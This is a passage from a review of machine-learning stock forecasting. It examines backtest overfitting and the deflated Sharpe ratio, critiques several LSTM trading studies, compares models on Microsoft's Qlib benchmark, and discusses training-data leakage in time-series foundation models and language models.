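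A 1-in-20 chance of doing this well by luck is suggestive for a single attempt. With two shares, the chance that at least one does this well by luck is about 10%, and with 14 independent attempts it is about 50%. Spulbăr and Ene write that larger networks "tested informally" had worse Sharpe ratios in the test period, but they don't say how many they tried. The second half therefore helped to choose the network, although the threshold came only from the first half.

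The choice of shares raises a similar problem, because Rheinmetall had already risen several-fold when the paper came out, and an investor in 2023 would have had to pick it from hundreds of European companies. In one of the paper's hypotheses, Rheinmetall is the share expected to do better. Spulbăr and Ene call their protocol pre-registered but cite no registration. An investor who split money equally between the two shares in the second half and followed the rule on both would have earned about 62%, compared with 67% from holding both.

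They also compare their Sharpe ratio of 2.24 with Fischer and Krauss's ratio of 2.3 after costs. The standard error is about 0.2 over the 23 years that Fischer and Krauss studied, but about 0.9 over 15 months.

### The best of many strategies without skill

Suppose someone emails a market forecast to 1,024 people, telling half of them that prices will rise next month and half that they will fall. The sender then drops everyone who got the wrong forecast and repeats this with the rest. After ten months, one person has seen ten correct forecasts in a row and has no way of knowing about the other 1,023 people. In *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) use a version of this old swindle to explain why a backtest means little unless we know how many strategies the researcher tried.

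They work out how good the best of N strategies should look if none has any skill. Over y years, the measured Sharpe ratio of a strategy whose true ratio is zero follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1/√y. If the N strategies are independent, the expected value of the highest ratio is approximately

E[max] ≈ (1/√y) × [(1 − γ) Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))]

where γ is the Euler-Mascheroni constant, about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Z⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. For 100 strategies over one year, the two points are Z⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33 and Z⁻¹(0.9963) = 2.68. The weighted average is 0.423 × 2.33 + 0.577 × 2.68, or about 2.53. A researcher who tries 100 useless strategies on a year of data should therefore expect the best of them to have a Sharpe ratio of about 2.5.

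| Independent strategies tried | 1 year of data | 5 years | 27 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 0.63 |

The length of the test affects the expected best Sharpe ratio much more than the number of strategies tried. Trying ten times as many strategies over a single year raises it by less than 1, while extending the test from one year to 27 cuts it to a fifth. Even if Döbelt's 16 designs were independent, the best of them should have reached a ratio of about 0.35 by luck over 27 years, half the sector version's 0.69. The same formula also gives the shortest backtest worth trusting. Bailey and colleagues calculate that with five years of data, 45 independent tries are enough to expect a best Sharpe ratio of 1 by luck alone.

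Real tries are rarely independent, since two networks that differ only in their number of cells make similar trades. For example, Bailey and colleagues generated 1,000 days of random prices and searched 8,800 monthly trading rules, which differed in the day of entry, the holding period, the loss that triggers a sale, and whether to buy or sell short. The best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A standard test on that rule alone would put the chance that its true ratio is below zero at less than 1%, although the prices contained no pattern. By the formula, about 100 independent strategies would produce a best ratio of 1.27 over four years, so the 8,800 overlapping rules behaved roughly like 100 separate ones.

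If past results have no bearing on future ones, an overfitted strategy should earn about nothing afterwards. It can do worse when performance tends to return to a long-run level. The version with the best past results is then the one that has risen furthest above that level, and Bailey and colleagues show that it tends to lag behind the alternatives afterwards.

### Correcting for the number of tries

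Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, turned the formula into a test. The deflated Sharpe ratio is, despite its name, a probability. It measures how confident an investor can be that a strategy's true ratio is above zero, given that the researcher picked it from N tries:

DSR = Z[(SR − SR₀) √(T − 1) / √(1 − s·SR + (k − 1)/4 · SR²)]

SR is the strategy's daily Sharpe ratio, not annualised, and T is the number of days. SR₀ is the expected best daily ratio from N tries without skill. The skewness s is negative when large losses are more common than large gains. The kurtosis k is 3 for a bell curve and higher when extreme days are more frequent. Negative skewness and high kurtosis both lower the result for a profitable strategy.

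A strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.5 over one year and returns that follow a bell curve has a deflated Sharpe ratio of 99% if it was the only one the researcher tried, 82% if it was the best of ten, and 49% if it was the best of 100. *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018), a tutorial on the method, explains that SR₀ also depends on how widely the Sharpe ratios varied across the strategies tried. A researcher therefore has to disclose that spread as well as the number of strategies.

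A second measure evaluates the selection process instead of a single strategy. *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (2014) defines this probability as the chance that the strategy with the best results in one part of the data ranks below the median of all the strategies in the rest. To estimate it, a researcher divides the daily returns of every strategy tried into, say, 16 blocks. For each of the 12,870 ways to choose eight blocks, the researcher finds the best strategy on those eight and checks its rank on the other eight. If the strategies have no skill, the best one ranks in the bottom half about 50% of the time. For a process that finds real skill, the percentage should be far lower.

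The usual safeguard is to hold back a test period, as Spulbăr and Ene did. Bailey and colleagues object that this ignores the number of tries. A researcher who dislikes the result on the test period can change the design and run the test again. By the twentieth attempt, a useless strategy should have passed a test at the 95% level, according to *FAQs on backtest overfitting*. Researchers also know roughly what happened to prices during the test period, and this can influence their designs even if they run the test only once. Bailey and colleagues cite advice against holding back a test period when the sample has fewer than 1,000 observations. Spulbăr and Ene had 626 and 658 forecasts, and tested on half of each set.

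An outsider cannot make either correction, because the deflated ratio requires the number of strategies tried and the probability of overfitting requires the full record of every strategy that failed. Harvey (2013) proposes a way to discount any reported Sharpe ratio for multiple tests, but it requires an assumption about how many tests there were. In *Sharpe Ratio Inference*, López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd (2026) still list failing to correct for multiple testing and reporting a ratio without its statistical significance among five recurring errors. Both errors appear in Spulbăr and Ene and in the studies of German and Swedish shares below.

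### A 66% return on German shares

Gülmez (2024), in *Stock price prediction using the sand cat swarm optimization*, reports one of the highest returns in recent work on LSTMs. A portfolio based on the network's forecasts for stocks in the DAX, the main German share index, earned an annualised 66.25% with a Sharpe ratio of 2.91, against 47.45% for the index.

The index's Sharpe ratio was 3.07. Gülmez gives that figure in the body of the paper, but the abstract includes only the portfolio's 2.91. The portfolio earned more than the index because it took more risk, with a volatility of 15.7% against 10.9%. An investor who borrowed money to hold about 1.4 times as much of the index would have had the same volatility and a slightly higher return. Gülmez does not mention trading costs, which would widen the gap.

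The test period was short and unusually good. The data span five years between 2018 and 2023, and the test uses the last fifth, about one year. The DAX gained about 20% in 2023 and less than a third in any twelve months ending that year, so the index return of 47.45% is probably an annualised gain from an even shorter period.

Gülmez compared 11 models: the new LSTM, four other LSTMs and six models of other kinds. The number of networks tried to find the winner is much larger but unknown. "Sand cat swarm optimisation" is a search procedure that tries out network settings and moves towards the better ones. The options listed for settings such as the number of layers, the cells in each layer and the learning rate allow about 22 million different networks, and Gülmez does not report how many the search tested. The best of about 300 independent strategies without skill should have a Sharpe ratio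 of 2.9 over one year. The search aimed for a low forecast error, not a high Sharpe ratio, so this comparison is only indicative.

The search may also have used the test data. Gülmez describes training on the first 80% of the data and validating on "the next available period", but the remaining 20% was reserved for testing. If the validation and test periods overlap, the settings were partly fitted to the test data.

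The forecasts are weak. The winning LSTM's average MAPE was 3.2%, about twice the usual daily move of a large German share, so if these are next-day forecasts, as they appear to be, repeating the last close would have been more accurate. Gülmez did not include that forecast. The LSTM did beat the paper's ARIMA model, which had an average MAPE of 7.4%, but that model was probably forecasting many days ahead without updating, while the LSTM received each new price. Kesri and Salhi's ARIMA model had an error of only 2.6% on Tesla, a much more volatile share.

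The choice of companies also involves hindsight. The 29 shares in the results include Porsche AG, which went public only in September 2022 and so cannot have had five years of prices.

### Twenty-nine Stockholm shares

Fjellström (2022), in *Long Short-Term Memory Neural Network for Financial Time Series*, used a much longer test, from 2007 to January 2020, on the shares in Stockholm's OMX30 index. As in Fischer and Krauss, the networks predict whether a share will beat the day's median return. Fjellström trained 11 LSTMs of three cells each from different starting weights and combined their predictions by vote. The portfolio buys every share that enough of the networks predict will beat the median and holds it until that is no longer the case.

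| Portfolio | Average daily return | Standard deviation | Annual return divided by volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM picks | 0.0397% | 1.23% | 0.51 |
| All 29 shares | 0.0336% | 1.43% | 0.37 |
| Random picks | 0.0159% | 0.74% | 0.34 |

The random portfolio is a poor benchmark. Shares picked at random from the 29 should earn the same on average as all 29 together, but this portfolio earned less than half as much, with about half the volatility. This is probably because it held a random number of shares each day and left the rest of the money in cash. Beating it mainly shows that the LSTM portfolio was more fully invested.

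The lead over all 29 shares is 0.006% a day, about 1.5% a year, and Fjellström did not include trading costs. At 5 basis points per half-turn, the lead disappears if the portfolio replaces more than about 6% of its holdings a day, which a rule based on daily forecasts could easily do. Chance could also explain the lead. The published standard deviations imply that it is at most 1.7 standard errors above zero, even if the two portfolios' returns were perfectly correlated. The LSTM portfolio earned more in seven of the 13 years and less in five, and most of its lead came from 2008, when it fell half as much as the other portfolio. Fjellström reports that the networks' accuracy was close to 50%.

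Some of the design choices also drew on the test results. Fjellström set the 30-day retraining interval by trial and error, partly because accuracy fell towards the end of longer test periods, and tested different vote thresholds, of which eight out of 11 gave the highest portfolio return. Among 11 independent designs without skill, the best should be about 1.6 standard errors ahead by chance, and the LSTM's lead is at most slightly larger. The 11 voting rules overlap heavily, so this comparison overstates the effect, but the lead is too small to remain convincing after much selection.

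The sample of 29 companies uses the index's February 2020 membership for the whole period from 2002, leaving out one company whose prices did not go back far enough. This creates survivorship bias, which raises the returns of all three portfolios and probably helps the LSTM most if the network learned to buy shares that had just fallen.

### After the backtest ends

If selection inflates backtests, results should fall when a strategy is run on data its designers had not seen. In 2017 Antti Suhonen, Matthias Lennkh and Fabrice Perez compared the backtests of 215 strategies that banks sold to investors with their records after launch. The median Sharpe ratio fell by 73%. The fall was more than 30 percentage points larger for the most complex strategies than for the simplest. That is a bad sign for LSTMs, though the sample consists of rules that banks promoted across several asset classes, not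 neural networks that pick shares.

The academic evidence shows a smaller drop. In 2016 David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff studied 97 published patterns in US share returns. Average returns were 26% lower between the end of the original study's data and its publication, and 58% lower afterwards. Traders could hardly have learned of a pattern from an unpublished study, so McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% as an upper limit on the effect of selection. They attribute the other 32 points to investors trading on the published research. Using later data, Brogaard and co-authors attribute much less of the decline to publication and more to improved liquidity.

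The two figures differ partly because banks and journals select results differently. A bank can run thousands of backtests and launch only the best, whereas a published pattern has usually needed some economic reason and a referee's approval. LSTM studies are probably closer to the banks' position, because changing a network's settings takes little effort and few researchers count their attempts.

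None of the LSTM studies discussed so far traded real money, and none reports an audited record from a fund that trades on a recurrent network's forecasts. Publishing the rule first and the results later is a cheaper test than trading real money. Bailey and colleagues praise Leinweber and Sisk, who presented a strategy at a conference and announced that they would report its performance on the next six months of data.

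Six months is rarely long enough to test a strategy, however. A strategy's measured Sharpe ratio takes about (2/SR)² years to reach two standard errors above zero, where SR is its true annual ratio. If the Rheinmetall rule's true ratio were 2.24, ten months of trading would be enough. If the true ratio were 73% lower, at about 0.6, the test would take 11 years, and both the LSTM and the market would have changed by then.

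## LSTMs and newer models compared on the same Chinese stocks

The studies so far used different stocks, dates, trading costs and comparison models, so a Sharpe ratio of 2.9 in one and 0.4 in another doesn't show which model forecasts better. Qlib, an open-source platform for computer-driven investing that Microsoft released in 2020, has a public benchmark that removes most of these differences. It tests an LSTM and 21 other models on the same stocks and dates, and applies the same trading rule to all their forecasts.

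### The data, the split and the trading rule

The stocks are the members of the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. Microsoft offers two sets of inputs. Alpha360 contains raw price and volume data, with six numbers a day for the last 60 days. An LSTM processes it one day at a time. Alpha158 contains 158 indicators that people designed from the same kind of data. The LSTM receives only 20 of these, chosen for their importance to a tree-based model.

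The standard set-up in Qlib's *Workflow* trains on 2008 to 2014, validates on 2015 and 2016, and tests from January 2017 to 1 August 2020. The models are not refitted during the test period, so forecasts for 2020 use weights fitted to data that ended more than five years earlier. The default target is the return from the next day's close to the close after that. This leaves a day between the signal and the purchase, which removes most of the bid-ask bounce that makes Fischer and Krauss's results harder to interpret.

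The simulated portfolio starts with 100 million yuan and holds 50 stocks. Each day it sells the five holdings with the lowest forecasts and buys the five highest-ranked stocks it does not own. Buying costs 0.05% and selling costs 0.15%, with the difference due largely to China's tax on share sales. The simulation blocks trades in stocks that have moved by 9.5% or more, since Chinese exchanges cap most daily moves at 10%. The portfolio takes no short positions, so the benchmark compares its return with the index's. The information ratio is the portfolio's average return above the index divided by the standard deviation of that difference, annualized.

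Microsoft trained each model 20 times from different random starting points and published the average and spread of the results. Few of the LSTM studies discussed earlier did this.

### The information coefficient

Qlib scores forecasts by their information coefficient (IC), the correlation across all the stocks between one day's forecasts and the returns that followed. The published figure is the average over every day of the test. The stability ratio (ICIR) is that average divided by the standard deviation of the daily values. For example, daily coefficients of 0.15, −0.08 and 0.08 have an average of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.118, so the stability ratio is 0.42.

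A coefficient of 0.05 sounds negligible. Its square is 0.0025, so the forecasts explain 0.25% of the variance in returns across stocks, and they pick the better-than-average stocks only about 51.6% of the time. But a portfolio can concentrate on the highest forecasts. Suppose the returns of the 300 stocks on a given day have a standard deviation of 2%. The 50 stocks with the highest forecasts lie about 1.5 standard deviations above the average forecast, so they should beat the average stock by

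0.05 × 2% × 1.5 = 0.15% a day

That is about 38% a year before costs. Replacing all 50 stocks every day would cost 0.20% a day, more than the return from the forecasts, so a rule that replaces only five makes sense.

### The LSTM and its rivals

The table gives averages over 20 runs from the newer of two published versions of the benchmark. LightGBM, XGBoost and CatBoost are gradient-boosted trees. The GRU is a recurrent network with fewer gates than an LSTM. A Transformer uses attention, which weighs every day in the window against every other, instead of recurrent memory. HIST combines a stock's history with information from related companies, and DoubleEnsemble combines many LightGBM models.

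| Inputs | Model | Information coefficient | Stability ratio | Return above index, per year | Information ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw prices (Alpha360) | HIST | 0.052 | 0.35 | 9.9% | 1.37 |
| | GRU | 0.049 | 0.38 | 7.2% | 0.97 |
| | LSTM | 0.045 | 0.35 | 6.5% | 0.90 |
| | LightGBM | 0.040 | 0.30 | 5.6% | 0.76 |
| | XGBoost | 0.039 | 0.29 | 3.4% | 0.45 |
| | Transformer | 0.011 | 0.07 | −2.7% | −0.34 |
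| Designed indicators (Alpha158) | DoubleEnsemble | 0.054 | 0.43 | 11.7% | 1.34 |
| | LightGBM | 0.045 | 0.37 | 9.0% | 1.02 |
| | XGBoost | 0.050 | 0.38 | 7.8% | 0.91 |
| | Linear model | 0.040 | 0.30 | 6.9% | 0.92 |
| | LSTM, 20 indicators | 0.032 | 0.24 | 3.8% | 0.56 |
| | Transformer | 0.026 | 0.21 | 2.7% | 0.40 |

On raw prices the LSTM beats all three boosted-tree models, which suggests that processing the days in order helps when there are no indicators to summarise them. On the designed indicators it loses to a linear model. LightGBM's best result, 9.0%, is well above the LSTM's best, so an investor with a good set of indicators had little reason to use a recurrent network. Microsoft cautions that it had few resources for tuning and that some models may be able to do better than the table shows.

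The LSTM's signal is almost certainly real. Its daily coefficient had a standard deviation of about 0.13, so its average over the test's roughly 870 trading days was about ten standard errors above zero. But the coefficient was probably negative on more than a third of days.

The profit is much less certain. The standard deviation of the LSTM's return across the 20 runs was about 3 percentage points, so one run could easily have returned 3% and another 10% with identical settings and data. The GRU's lead of 0.7 points over the LSTM is within this noise. All 20 runs also cover the same 3.6 years of market history. Over that length of time an information ratio has a standard error of about 0.5, so the LSTM's 0.90 is less than two standard errors above zero.

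### From the coefficient to a return

A rule of thumb links forecasting skill to risk-adjusted return:

information ratio ≈ information coefficient × √(number of independent bets a year)

The portfolio theorist Richard Grinold published it in 1989 as the "fundamental law of active management". If an investor sizes each bet in proportion to its forecast, and measures forecasts and returns in standard deviations, the average gain per bet equals the coefficient and the standard deviation of the gain is about 1. Over N independent bets, the average total gain is N times the coefficient, but its standard deviation is only about √N, so the ratio of the two is about the coefficient times √N. With a coefficient of 0.05, 100 independent bets a year give a ratio of 0.5, and 400 give 1.0.

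The rule gives an absurdly high ratio for Qlib's LSTM on raw prices if every forecast counts as an independent bet. Forecasts for 300 stocks on 252 days would make 75,600 bets a year, and 0.0448 × √75,600 is 12.3. The measured ratio of 0.90 implies only about 400 independent bets.

Correlation between stocks accounts for part of the gap, because one piece of news can make many forecasts right or wrong at once, as with Fischer and Krauss's same-day picks. If the 300 stocks were independent, chance alone would give the daily coefficient a standard deviation of 1/√300, or 0.058. The LSTM's coefficient had a standard deviation of 0.13, which is what chance would produce with about 60 independent stocks. This figure is rough, because some of the variation may come from real changes in how well the forecasts worked. With 60 bets a day, the rule gives a ratio of 5.5.

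The trading rule accounts for more. It can't short stocks, so it makes little use of forecasts that a stock will do badly. It also replaces a tenth of the portfolio each day, so it holds a stock for about ten days on average, based on a forecast that covers only one day.

Trading costs take most of the remaining return. Buying and selling a tenth of the portfolio each day costs 10% × (0.05% + 0.15%), or 0.02% a day, about 5% a year. A sample LightGBM run in Microsoft's *QLib Documentation* (2025) lost about as much to costs, returning 15.2% a year above the index before them and 10.3% after. The benchmark table does not label its returns as before or after costs, but its 9.0% for LightGBM is closer to the after-cost figure. If the LSTM's 6.5% is also after costs, its return before costs was about 11.4%, with an information ratio of about 1.6.

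On that reading, trading costs took more than two-fifths of the LSTM's profit, but it would have broken even at costs of about 23 basis points per half-turn. Döbelt's base LSTM broke even at 3.1 basis points on large US stocks. Much of the difference arises because the Chinese portfolio replaced its holdings slowly, though Chinese share prices may also have been easier to predict in those years. The comparison is imperfect, because an investor who beats the index is still fully exposed to a fall in Chinese shares.

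### The same order, with exceptions

Ranking the models by information coefficient gives nearly the same order as ranking them by return, with a rank correlation of about 0.90 on raw prices and 0.84 on the designed indicators. By either measure, the LSTM ranks ninth of 19 models on raw prices and 14th of 18 on the designed indicators.

The exceptions are large enough to matter to someone picking a single model. An LSTM with an added attention layer has the third-highest coefficient on raw prices but only the tenth-highest return. On the designed indicators, an ordinary neural network matches LightGBM's 9.0% return despite a lower coefficient (0.038 against 0.045). The coefficient weights all 300 stocks equally, while the portfolio's return depends mainly on the 50 or so ranked highest.

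Returns are also more sensitive to the details of the simulation. An earlier version of the Qlib table lists XGBoost with a coefficient of 0.048 on the designed indicators and a return of 11.1%. The newer version lists 0.050 and 7.8%. Microsoft rewrote the backtest between the two versions, and changes to the price data may also have contributed. A three-point gap between two models can therefore be smaller than the effect of a software update.

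### Pre-trained models on US stocks

The best models on Qlib's raw prices build on a recurrent network that reads a single stock, usually by adding information from other stocks. A plain Transformer, the design behind modern language models, did far worse than the LSTM. Researchers have since turned to time-series foundation models, which are large Transformers pre-trained on millions of series from many fields. These models can forecast a new series without further training.

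Rahimikia, Ni and Wang tested these models on US stocks from 2001 to 2023 in *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (2025, revised November 2026). They did not include an LSTM, but the task is close to Fischer and Krauss's. Each model predicts a stock's next-day return using only its past returns, up to 512 days of them. A portfolio buys the tenth of stocks with the highest forecasts, sells short the tenth with the lowest, and rebalances daily.

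The study compared the foundation models with linear models, small neural networks and boosted trees. The table gives results before costs for forecasts based on 512 days of past returns. Chronos is Amazon's foundation model.

| Model | Training | Return per year | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | US returns up to each test year | 47.0% | 6.39 |
| Chronos, large | Amazon's original data only | 20.2% | 2.92 |
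| Chronos, large | Amazon's data, then US returns | about zero | at most 0.07 |
| Chronos, small | US returns only, from scratch | 36.8% | 5.42 |

General pre-training did not help here. Amazon's released Chronos model earned less than half as much as CatBoost, and further training on stock returns made it worse. A smaller version of Chronos did much better when Rahimikia and colleagues trained it from scratch on financial data alone. More data helped some models further. A version of TimesFM, Google's foundation model, reached a Sharpe ratio of 7.62 after training on returns from 94 countries and regions together with company characteristics. Artificially generated series helped about as much as the company characteristics, so the gain did not depend on the characteristics' financial content.

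CatBoost's forecasts had an R-squared of −0.03%, measured against a forecast of zero, and got the direction right 51.2% of the time. Forecasts this poor can still produce a strong portfolio because ranking stocks ignores the scale of the forecasts. For example, correctly scaled forecasts with a correlation of 0.05 have an R-squared of 0.25%. Tripling them all lowers R-squared to −0.75% but doesn't change the ranking or the portfolio.

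No investor could have earned these Sharpe ratios. The portfolios include many smaller companies, where the forecasts worked better, and assume trades at the same closing prices that produced the signal. Rahimikia and colleagues present the ratios as a way to compare models, not as achievable returns. If CatBoost's portfolio replaced every holding daily, it would break even at a trading cost of about 9 basis points per half-turn. When they tested trading costs, some models kept a positive Sharpe ratio at 20 basis points, but none of the reported models did at 40. They used one fixed random starting point throughout, so small gaps between models may be noise.

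Costs therefore still limit daily trading with the newer designs. When past returns are the only input, boosted trees remain hard for an LSTM to beat, and they take far less computing to train than a foundation model.

### When the training data contain the test period

Splitting the data by date guarantees an out-of-sample test only if the model starts from random weights. A pre-trained model has already been fitted to data its developer collected, which may extend past the start of the test period. If those data include stock prices from 2015, a test on 2015 is no longer out-of-sample.

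Rahimikia and colleagues avoided this by training their own foundation models from scratch for every test year, on data up to the end of the year before. Their foundation-model experiments used about 50,000 hours of graphics-processor time, which few researchers can afford. They acknowledge that the released models may have benefited from overlapping data. Those models still lost to CatBoost, so any such benefit would strengthen the case against them.

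A cheaper method is to test on dates after the model's release. Dewage, De Silva and Mondal (2026), in *Hybrid Neural-Classical Correction for Frozen Time Series Foundation Models*, came close to this in August 2026. They used TimesFM with its weights frozen to forecast ten large US technology stocks minute by minute during the first hour of trading. Their data run from December 2024 to January 2026, and they took several precautions:

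- All inputs come from before 9:30 a.m., when the market opens, and all targets from 9:30 to 10:30.
- The 186 training days come first, then 40 validation days, then 40 test days. (Netflix has fewer.)
- The volatility figures that scale the inputs come from the training days alone.
- The validation days decide only when training stops.

Dewage and colleagues do not say when TimesFM's training data end. But the TimesFM paper they cite dates from 2024, and their test days fall around the end of 2025, so the training data are unlikely to include those days.

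The frozen TimesFM's forecasts had an average correlation of only 0.06 with the returns over the 60 minutes of each day, compared with 0.35 for an LSTM trained on the ten stocks. The best system, which corrected TimesFM's output with a small network and a random forest, reached 0.37. These correlations are calculated across minutes for one stock, so they are not comparable with Qlib's information coefficient.

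They are also suspiciously high. The LSTM's RMSE was about 10% below a simple historical average's, which means it explained about 20% of the variance of one-minute returns up to an hour ahead. Its mean absolute error was only 3% lower, so most of the gain came from a few large moves. One possible cause is that the first minute's return may include the jump from the previous close. Trading before the opening would already have revealed most of that jump, and nobody could still buy at the old price. Dewage and colleagues did not model trading costs. Their test was also short, covering 40 days and ten stocks that tend to move together, two of which are share classes of the same company.

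Language models carry the same danger, but it is harder to detect. A model trained in 2024 has processed many articles about the rise of Nvidia's shares in 2023. If a researcher prompts it to choose stocks as of January 2023, it may favour Nvidia because of those articles, even if every document in the prompt is from 2022. *The New Quant* (Fu, 2025), a survey of language models in finance, recommends checking for this with dated collections of text, and simulating trades only on documents available at the time.

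*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 studies that tested trading systems built on language models. Only 50 reported splitting their data in date order, and 47 reported explicit trading costs. Even those 50 avoid leaking future information into the test only if the test period also begins after the language model's training data end.

### What a shared benchmark leaves open

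Qlib's models all start from random weights in the standard set-up, so they avoid this problem. They are also tested under the same rules, which makes comparing them far more informative than comparing results from separate papers. But the results cover only 300 large Chinese companies over three and a half years. A model that ranks those stocks well might not work on US stocks, where trading costs, investors and short-term patterns differ.

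Repeated use has also made the test period less reliable. It ended in August 2020, and Microsoft added most of the newer designs in 2021 and 2022, when developers could already see how each change to a model affected its test score. HIST, the leader on raw prices, was added in April 2022. If the 37 rows in the two tables were independent models without skill, the best should still have an information ratio of about 1.1 by luck over a test this long. Qlib's models do have skill and resemble one another, so 1.1 overstates the effect of luck, but HIST's lead over the LSTM is only 0.47.

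Problems with the data make the numbers harder to reproduce. The prices come from Yahoo Finance, and Microsoft warns that they may not be perfect. Microsoft also withdrew the official dataset at one point because of data security rules and directed users to a version that volunteers maintain.

More than six years of prices have accumulated since the test ended. Retraining the 22 models with their published settings and scoring them once on the later years would show how much of the ranking stays the same.
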